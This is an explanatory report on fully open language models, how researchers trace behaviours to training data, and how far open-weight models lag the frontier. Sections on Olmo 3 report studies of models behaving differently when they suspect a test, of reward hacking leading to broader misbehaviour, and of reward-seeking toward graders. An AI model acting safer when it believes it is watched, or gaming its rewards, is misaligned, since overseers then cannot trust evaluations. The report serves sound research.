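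Researchers can also change a model's training data and retrain it. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) describes an accidental fault in OLMo 2, which complied with some harmful requests when they came with harmless formatting instructions. The fault arose in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In *Probe based data attribution*, Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying the inside of models, investigated a harmful behaviour from this stage of OLMo 2's training. It ranked the pairs by their likely contribution to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated preference training from the checkpoint just before it. The experiment required the pairs, the training code and that checkpoint.

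Even with all of a model's training data, researchers cannot always find the cause of a behaviour. When researchers asked successive versions of Olmo 3 to choose a sauce, it picked pesto 5% of the time after its early training, 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after preference training. Its brand preferences shifted too, so the researchers searched 260,000 preference pairs for mentions of its favourite brands in answers to requests for advice. The brands appeared three times in the preferred answers and once in the rejected ones, so the model's preferences probably came from less direct associations that a keyword search cannot find.

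### The fully open developers

EleutherAI set the precedent with Pythia in 2023. It trained models of several sizes on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers could compare a small and a large model that had trained on exactly the same text up to that point. The table lists Pythia and its main successors.

| Model | Developer | Parameters in billions | Trillions of training tokens | Main support |
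|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI | 0.07 to 12 | 0.3 | donated computing |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Hugging Face | 3 | 11.2 | the company |
| Apertus (2025) | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre | 8 and 70 | 15 | Swiss public money |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Stanford and volunteers | 32 | about 6.4 | computing from Google |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Ai2 | 7 and 32 | about 6 | philanthropy, US government, Nvidia |
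| K2-V2 (2025) | Institute of Foundation Models | 70 | about 12 | Abu Dhabi |

All of them publish weights, code, checkpoints and either the data or instructions for rebuilding it. Marin's team also publishes its plans and failed experiments as it goes. Ai2 is a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million for open models, far more than a university department could raise.

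Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who built the model in the first column, report the scores below in *Olmo 3*. Alibaba publishes only the weights for Qwen 3.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B | Apertus 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
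| PopQA (little-known facts) | 30.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 30.7 |

Apertus does not reason at length before answering, which explains much of its low scores in maths and programming. It has the best score on PopQA, where reasoning helps less. Olmo comes close to Qwen 3 overall, although Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens.

But Qwen 3 dates from April 2025, and Alibaba and its competitors have since released newer models. The strongest newer model from any of these groups is probably K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters. In September 2026 Interconnects listed it at 37.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 48.6 for GLM-5.3 and 45.6 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a third as many parameters as K2-Horizon. K2-Horizon had 1,200 downloads, while GLM-5.3, released on the same day, had 410,000.

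Small models are better for many experiments. Pythia had become too old for some of these, since its largest version does no better than guessing on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released a replacement, five models with 0.275 to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints between them. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest nearly matches SmolLM3 after training on less than half as many tokens. The main training run for the smallest takes about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that costs about 8 × 24 × $5 = $960, so a university group could afford to retrain it from scratch on different data.

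### Olmo 3 from start to finish

Ai2 calls the complete record of a model's training its "model flow". Olmo 3's model flow begins with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, code and scientific papers. Researchers can download the exact mixture, the pool of nine trillion cleaned tokens that Ai2 drew it from, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for experiments that need less compute. They also get checkpoints from throughout the run and the software that removed duplicates.

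In mid-training, the model is trained on another 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and questions with answers. Ai2 deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model has seen examples of what an assistant does. A researcher who did not know this might credit later training with an ability the model already had. A further stage uses long documents, mainly scientific papers, to increase the length of text the model can handle to about 65,000 tokens. Ai2 again publishes the mixture and the larger pool for both stages.

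Post-training begins with fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training follows, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, the software compares how much more probable each answer has become since the start of the stage:

margin = (log p of better answer now − log p at start) − (log p of worse answer now − log p at start)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole answer. Training shifts the weights to increase the margin. The last stage is reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers get the examples, pairs and problems, with checkpoints after each stage. They do not get the model's attempts at the problems during reinforcement learning, and the preference stage has only one checkpoint.

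Ai2 also released versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues made them because other researchers had found that, on some open-weight models, random rewards improved maths scores as much as correct ones did. Test questions in the earlier training data could explain this. For Olmo, Ai2 removed practice problems that overlapped with the earlier data.

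The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. That figure leaves out most of the experiments that produced the recipe, so it understates what another group would need to spend to design its own.

### Finding where behaviour comes from

A reasoning model sometimes writes that a request looks like a test. Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models' refusal rates for harmful requests are 3 to 18 percentage points higher when they do this, so safety tests can make models look safer than they are. Olmo 3.1, which differs from Olmo 3 only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, made such remarks nearly twice as often.

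Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, used the model's training checkpoints to find out when it starts to remark that it is being tested. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and had another model flag any such remarks. At the end of pretraining, the remarks appeared in about 1.2% of the answers that contained readable reasoning. They became much more common in fine-tuning, fell sharply in preference training and rose again by about half during reinforcement learning.

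The training data explain the first rise. DeepSeek's R1 had written the example answers, and 21% of its answers to safety-related requests already contained such remarks. The fall is harder to explain. In the preference pairs, 8% of the better answers contained such remarks and only 1.6% of the worse ones did, so increasing the margin between better and worse answers should have encouraged the habit. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many better answers without such remarks, but the method rewards the difference between answers, so this does not really explain the fall. They also used the 7-billion-parameter model's training data, although they tested the 32-billion-parameter model, for which Ai2 publishes separate datasets.

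Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tried to predict what a model would learn from a preference dataset before anyone trained it on that data. Ai2 reports that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs of answers in which the preferred one complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. The method also revealed a change nobody would have tested for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

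Ai2's account partly promotes its own models, but a separate study had similar results. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model became stronger during fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. They subtracted the activations on the worse answers from those on the better ones and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction of each value. The ranking of values by this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with their ranking by actual change, where 1 would mean the same order. Two groups therefore predicted side effects without training the model, which would be useful to any developer.

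### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Olmo 3 is much smaller than frontier models, and other companies' models generated much of its post-training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk say it is unclear whether their findings would apply elsewhere. A frontier developer might not train on answers in which a fifth of the reasoning mentions a test.

Results from open models can sometimes be compared directly with results from closed ones. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on unwanted habits in Gemini, such as confusion about the date. Removing the fine-tuning examples that showed a habit often failed to remove the habit. Engels and Nanda compared Gemini's post-training with Olmo's and traced two habits mostly to the model that had written the example answers. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports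 the same problem in Olmo 3 alone, but favours the explanation that many habits appear whenever a model starts acting as an assistant. The problem therefore seems to affect both a frontier model and an open one, though its cause is uncertain.

Attempts to repeat closed developers' findings have had mixed results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some of the same effect in a small Olmo model.

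*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tests whether a model has learned to please whatever grades its work instead of doing the task as intended. According to OpenAI, the researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks that imply opposite grader preferences. The more the copies' behaviour on the same task differs in line with those preferences, the more the model is a reward seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied this test to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the effect.

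That was a student's course project, and Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to develop the trait. Even so, treating Olmo as a small copy of a frontier model would be a mistake. Methods probably transfer to frontier models better than measurements do. A developer of closed models can try Goodfire's technique on its own preference data, but outsiders cannot check the result.

Researchers who want a model closer to the frontier can use Kimi K3, for example, if they can afford the servers. They can study its activations and fine-tune it, but they cannot search its training data.

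### Why fewer models come with their data

In a sample of heavily downloaded Hugging Face models, Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and earlier, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025. The share for models that disclosed nothing about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. They call the models with available data truly open source, although the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training code.

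Part of the decline comes from a change in what people download. Early on, they favoured models like BERT, which Google had trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The steepest fall came in 2023, when the share of downloads going to models by individual users rose from 16.5% to 34%. A hobbyist who adapts an image generator may not describe the pictures they used, so the fall does not mean that half of the large developers became secretive.

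Copyright gives companies one reason to keep their training data secret. Meta's February 2023 paper on LLaMA listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the model's training data. Authors sued Meta that July and cited the list. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Books3 was also in the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. Disclosing sources helps copyright owners find their work in the training data, so withholding them may delay a lawsuit.

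The Apertus team tried to reduce this risk instead of hiding it. It excluded websites that had opted out of crawling by AI companies, including pages collected before the sites opted out. This removes some data, and a court could still find fault with what remains.

Competition is another reason for developers to withhold their training data. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become commercially valuable. Someone who downloads a model can see its design but not the mixture of data that made it good, so publishing the mixture would give away one of the few secrets an open-weight developer has left. Ai2 hopes other groups will copy its recipe and loses nothing when they do, but Moonshot might lose customers if they copied its recipe.

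### How open projects organise their work

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects. The projects include Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM, Meta's Llama, a Thai bank's language models and the work of Norway's national library. Several adapt existing weights to a language that the large developers serve badly. The researchers looked for mature, widely used models, so the study provides little evidence about why open projects fail.

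Researchers have found that a small, selected group usually does the early work on an open model, and that many more people join after release to contribute datasets, tests, software and adapted versions. This seems natural, since thousands of people can improve a dataset in their spare time but few can lend a thousand GPUs for the two months of the main training run. Some projects are companies with formal control over every decision, while others are loose networks of volunteers.

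A few projects have involved outsiders from the start. The BigScience workshop, which made the BLOOM model, had over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries, but it relied on Hugging Face to coordinate them and on the French government for subsidised supercomputer time. Marin works like an open-source software project. Contributors propose changes to the training code on GitHub, and others review them in public before they are merged.

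## How is the line between open models and the frontier drawn, and how wide is the gap?

On most general tests in 2026, the best open-weight models matched what the best closed models had scored three to six months earlier. On some less familiar tests, they were about seven months behind. Estimates differ because open models are better at some tasks than others, and because researchers calculate the gap in different ways. One set of scores can give a gap of four months or six, depending on a statistical rule.

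### Compute and access

When people ask how far open models are behind the frontier, they usually want to know what the models can do. Capability is hard to measure, so some people instead compare models by training compute or by who may use them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's training. For most language models it is roughly:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

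For Reflection's Beam, this gives 6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before reinforcement learning. Anyone can do this calculation for an open-weight model if its developer discloses the number of training tokens. Closed developers rarely disclose parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to guess the compute from other evidence, such as how many chips a company has. Epoch AI therefore puts a confidence label on each entry in its table of models. The table below gives its estimates from May 2026, with each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

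| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |

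By these estimates, OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, and 13 times as much as for its own gpt-oss-120b. xAI used 86 times as much for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for K2.5, and 119 times as much as DeepSeek did for V3.2. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, so the true ratios could be very different. The comparison is also going out of date, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

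Compute is a poor guide to capability. Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, and 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 from 2023, with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute. In its October 2025 table, Epoch AI put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 11 times as much as DeepSeek used five months later for V3, which scored higher. Training methods improve quickly, and a developer can use less compute by training on a stronger model's answers. Ranking models by compute would put Llama 3.1 nearer the frontier than Kimi K2.5, and people who have used both would disagree. Lawmakers still like compute because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

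Classifying models by whether people can download them leaves some cases unclear. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed for the 12 days before Moonshot published its weights, though Moonshot had promised to release them. The frontier is also hard to define, because some of the strongest closed models are not available to the public. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Nearly all estimates of the gap compare downloadable models with closed ones that the public can use.

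### How the ECI works

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. Once the best models all score near 100%, it can no longer separate them, and a test hard enough for them gives older models scores near zero. To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, researchers have to link easy tests to hard ones. The ECI does this with a formula that exam boards also use:

share of a benchmark solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

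Each model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark has its own difficulty, D, and its own s, which is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. Software then finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should solve half of it, and a model with a capability of 158 should solve 69%. On an older benchmark with a difficulty of 110, the same two models should solve 98% and 99%, so it hardly distinguishes them. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models have taken tests in common with each of them.

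The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores can change as new results come in. Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 table, so its distance from GPT-5 fell from 15 points to 9 although neither model had changed. A revision like that is about as large as the gap between open and closed models that the index is meant to measure.

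### Points and months

One can measure the gap as the number of points between an open model and the best closed model at the time, or as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, which is 6.1 points below the best closed model that day, GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7). The first closed model to reach 151.6 appears to have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, 153 days (about five months) before Kimi.

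Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi's gap in points jumped from 6.1 to 7.8, while its lag rose only from 153 to 156 days. The gap in points changes suddenly when a developer releases a model, whereas the lag grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out.

Epoch AI averaged both gaps over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open-weight model available each day, and got four months and 8 points. By the scores in its table, the gap was about 6 points just after Moonshot released K2.5 and K2.6, and 9.5 points in March, after GPT-5.4 Pro came out.

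These two averages do not seem to fit together. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose 9.4 points in 259 days, or about 13 points a year. At that speed, 8 points should take:

8 ÷ 13 × 12 = 7.4 months

Epoch AI itself compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch decides whether an open model has caught up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, its researchers recalculate the whole index many times, each time using a random sample of all their benchmark results, with repeats allowed. They count an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier closed leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

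For example, suppose Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2 points) in 6% of the samples, but beat Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) in only 3%. Epoch AI would count from 5 February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Kimi's lag on its release day would be 74 days instead of 153. The rule shortens the lag but doesn't change the gap in points. Epoch says the average lag would be six months without the rule.

Some of the remaining difference arises because the frontier moves in steps. Gemini 3 Pro took the frontier 1.9 points past Kimi's score of 151.6 in a single day. The frontier then rose another 4.3 points over the next five months, to GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi's 6.1-point deficit includes both increases, but only the second built up over months.

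Six months is the better estimate of how long ago a closed model first scored this well. The four-month figure measures how recently the closed leader was still within the margin of error, but noisier scores would shorten it even if open models had not improved.

It is also unclear whether the gap has widened. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The 90% confidence interval for the newer estimate of the gap is 7 to 11 points, which includes the earlier figure.

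### Other estimates

From METR's task lengths, on which closed models are ahead by a factor of 1.74, Mozilla also calculated a lag. By its estimate, the length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. Since 1.74 is 2 to the power of 0.8, open models are 0.8 doublings behind:

0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months

The estimated lag depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time for closed models were four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months.

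Others have used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, took each open model that set a record for open models and counted back from its release to the first closed model with the same score. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, did a similar calculation every month for 18 benchmarks and averaged the results. Cloutier and colleagues chose four benchmarks for the current generation of models, which work as agents, and measured how long open developers took to match the first closed models of that generation. Lambert's figure is his own judgement after following the field closely.

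The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October to compare models from different years on one scale. The index's design draws on the ECI, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

| Source | Date or period | Lag | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | ECI, average |
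| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without the 5% rule | ECI, daily average |
| Lambert | February 2026 | about 6 months | judgement |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 at release |
| Dborin | June 2026 | just under 5 months | average over 18 benchmarks |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months | time to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
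| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months | METR's task lengths |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months | furniture assembly |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months (93 days) | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Some of these estimates measure the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 at release. If Raschka had counted from the day the model appeared on Moonshot's API, the initial lag would have been 52 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on this index, was 175 days behind at release, roughly level with Claude Fable 5.

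The choice of test matters even more, and three reasonable methods gave different answers for how long open models took to match OpenAI's o1 models. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind the frontier at its release in January 2025, level with OpenAI's o1-preview from the previous September. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview, and an improved version did not match it until May, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, from 2025, used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and found that open models had not matched o1 after 11 months.

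The furniture test in the table is also unusual. Epoch AI gives models 60 photos from three IKEA builds to test visual and spatial reasoning. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so if progress was steady, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in hacking skills. By the end of October, Epoch had not repeated its general comparison from May, so its two newest figures both come from specialised tests.

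### What happens when the index changes

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, then the leader of its Intelligence Index. By September, on version 4.3 of the index, K3 scored 44 and the leaders scored 53.

The index became harder at the same time as stronger models came out, so the new tests don't necessarily explain all of the change. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. In version 4.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and added office tasks and long documents. Version 4.3 added harder agent tasks and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45%, according to the company's announcement, which The Code reproduced.

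The change to version 5 in late October is cleaner evidence that the size of the gap depends on the tests. On version 4.3, the best open model had by then returned to within three points of the leader, presumably because Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. On version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3.1 Pro 46 points and Claude Opus 5.5 58, a gap of 12. The models were the same, so the other nine points came from the new tests.

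Private or held-out tests now make up 60% of the index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter. One new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change, a stricter standard than whether the code runs.

IT之家 reports that Kimi lost most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test counts for 10% of the index, so it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points between the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. That test counts for 15% of the index, so it accounts for about 4 of the 11 points between those two models. Kimi led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index.

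IT之家 concludes that private questions have removed the score inflation that came from developers preparing for public ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new version also has different kinds of tasks. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from a well-known exam, so surprise questions don't seem to explain Kimi's low score there. Kimi may know less or be worse at science.

The size of the gap also depended heavily on whether a model's weights were available. Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights when version 5 appeared. The best models that people could download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both scored 32 points, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. The gap was therefore 26 points on 27 October, and it fell to 12 a week later when Moonshot released the weights.

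Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives it 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, a gap of 18. This is compatible with Raschka's lag of about three months, because a large jump by the leader immediately widens the gap in points without changing how long ago Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level.

### Reasons to think the gap is larger

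Epoch AI suspects that open developers train more aggressively for public benchmarks than closed ones do, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. It warns that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. Lambert agrees that public benchmarks are easier to overfit, and mentions such complaints about Alibaba's Qwen3.5. He advocates for open models, so he has little reason to disparage them.

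An average can also hide a serious weakness. Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a newer model, found 41%. That difference would matter much more to a law firm with long case files than a few index points. In professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 was rated 92 points above Kimi K3. By the Elo formula used in chess, that means graders would prefer Fable's work 63% of the time. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a summary of a RedMonk analysis, reports that K3 was also only tenth on the Vals Index, which emphasises practical agent tasks.

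The averages barely cover some skills. Artificial Analysis describes its index as mainly English text and tests visual reasoning separately, so a weakness like the one in Epoch's furniture test would hardly affect a model's score. The focus on English might also hide some strengths of Chinese models, so these omissions do not necessarily favour open models.

Closed developers may also have better models than the public can use. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Adding those 114 days to Ergo's 175 would put Amazon 289 days behind, but that overstates the gap because Ergo must also have existed for some time before its release. A fair comparison would date both models from the end of training, and nobody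 outside the companies has those dates.

Of these reasons, weaker performance on unfamiliar and private tests has the most convincing evidence, because several independent comparisons show it. The effect of unreleased models is real but probably varies a lot from one release to the next.

### Reasons to think it is smaller

Estimates go out of date within weeks. Epoch's four-month average ends on 28 May, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 1 September, Mozilla found a gap of 5 ECI points, compared with Epoch's average of 8. Mozilla's figure covers a single day, though, and Mozilla says the gap resets with every round of releases.

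Comparisons between the best models also leave out cost. By Artificial Analysis's figures, an average task on the Intelligence Index in July cost $0.94 with Kimi K3, $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Claude Fable 5. Sol, a closed model, scored within one point of Fable and two points above K3. A company with a fixed budget might well get more useful work from K3 than from Fable, but the case for K3 over Sol is much weaker because K3 was only 10% cheaper.

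Many closed models also let users choose how long the model works on a problem. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest setting, at $0.98 per task, and its highest, at $10.04. Its score of 58 is for the highest setting, so it would score about 35 at the lowest, three points more than GLM-5.3. For a customer who would never pay $10 for a task, the gap is therefore smaller than the headline figure. That customer could also choose GPT-6.1 Terra, a closed model in the top ten that costs $0.96 per task.

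For many jobs the frontier is irrelevant, because the customer only needs a model that is good enough. RedMonk uses the new OpenAI and Anthropic models of November 2025 as a rough standard for "good enough". According to @IT's summary, RedMonk concludes that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. That lag of five to eight months is similar to those in the table, but it no longer matters to a customer whose needs have not changed.

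### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open developers catch up twice as fast with each generation of models. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, and an open model first matched it in July 2024, almost 17 months later. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current generation, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

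Three generations are not much to base a trend on, particularly when the researchers chose the models and benchmarks for each one. Closed developers have also sped up. By the same article's count, the leading ones released a new model every 213 days in the first generation, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Open developers therefore took about 2.4 closed release cycles to catch up in the first generation, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 to 3.6 in the third. Measured this way, the whole industry has become faster and open developers have not gained on closed ones.

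In June, Dborin fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He did not take this projection very seriously, because the average lag over his 18 benchmarks had stayed flat and coding accounted for much of the apparent progress. In the comparison Raschka published on the projected date, the best open model was 93 days behind.

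Mozilla's figures also imply that open models are catching up. The length of task they can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap would close in about 11 months if both trends continued. Dborin's line is a good reason to be careful with such extrapolations. In February, Lambert thought that open models staying six to nine months behind was by far the most likely outcome.

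Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models' lag to grow to as much as nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented Nvidia chips and closed developers are making it harder to train on their models' outputs. It reports that Z.ai has already delayed releases for lack of chips. The article gives no calculation for the nine months, and the lag in early December was only three months, but delays alone could make it that long. Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September 2026, so the lag will reach nine months at the beginning of June 2027 if nobody releases an open-weight model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro before then.

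## How do capabilities pass from the frontier to smaller developers and their users?

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, although their developers have far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Smaller developers can partly make up for this by inventing more efficient methods, copying ones that already work, and training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation probably helps them most, and American and Chinese companies disagree bitterly about it. Once a developer publishes its model's weights, other people compress, adapt and host it, and some of the resulting versions end up in American products.

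### Inventing better methods

A more efficient training method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both halve the cost of training, the leader still has ten times as much to spend.

Scarce computing power gives developers a reason to use it efficiently. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of its group. Moonshot says new designs and better data made training Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. A leading developer might hesitate to try an unproven design in a training run that costs many times as much as a smaller developer's.

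But researchers also need compute to find out whether an idea works, and some ideas save more compute at larger scales. Leading developers can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Reasoning models and many other important advances came from OpenAI and Google, so Epoch thinks richer developers probably innovate faster.

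Followers still benefit from general progress, because a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach every year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The usual estimate is a factor of three, from a paper by Ho and colleagues that covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after:

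months = 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

This gives 25 months for a factor of 3, ten months for 16 and just under seven for 60. The lag on most general tests is three to six months, shorter than any of these. So followers must be getting help from something else, unless benchmarks overstate their capabilities or the leaders use much of their extra compute for other things. Even the factor of 60 may include some of this help, because MIRI's method uses the models that reached each level with the least compute, and some of those had probably been trained on stronger models' answers.

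### Copying what works

Developers behind the frontier learn about successful methods from published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Sometimes they only need to know that something is possible. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins much better than earlier programs. Before DeepMind published the details, a small academic team that knew only the broad design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. On a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch estimates that the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind.

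Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length, and several competitors built their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1.

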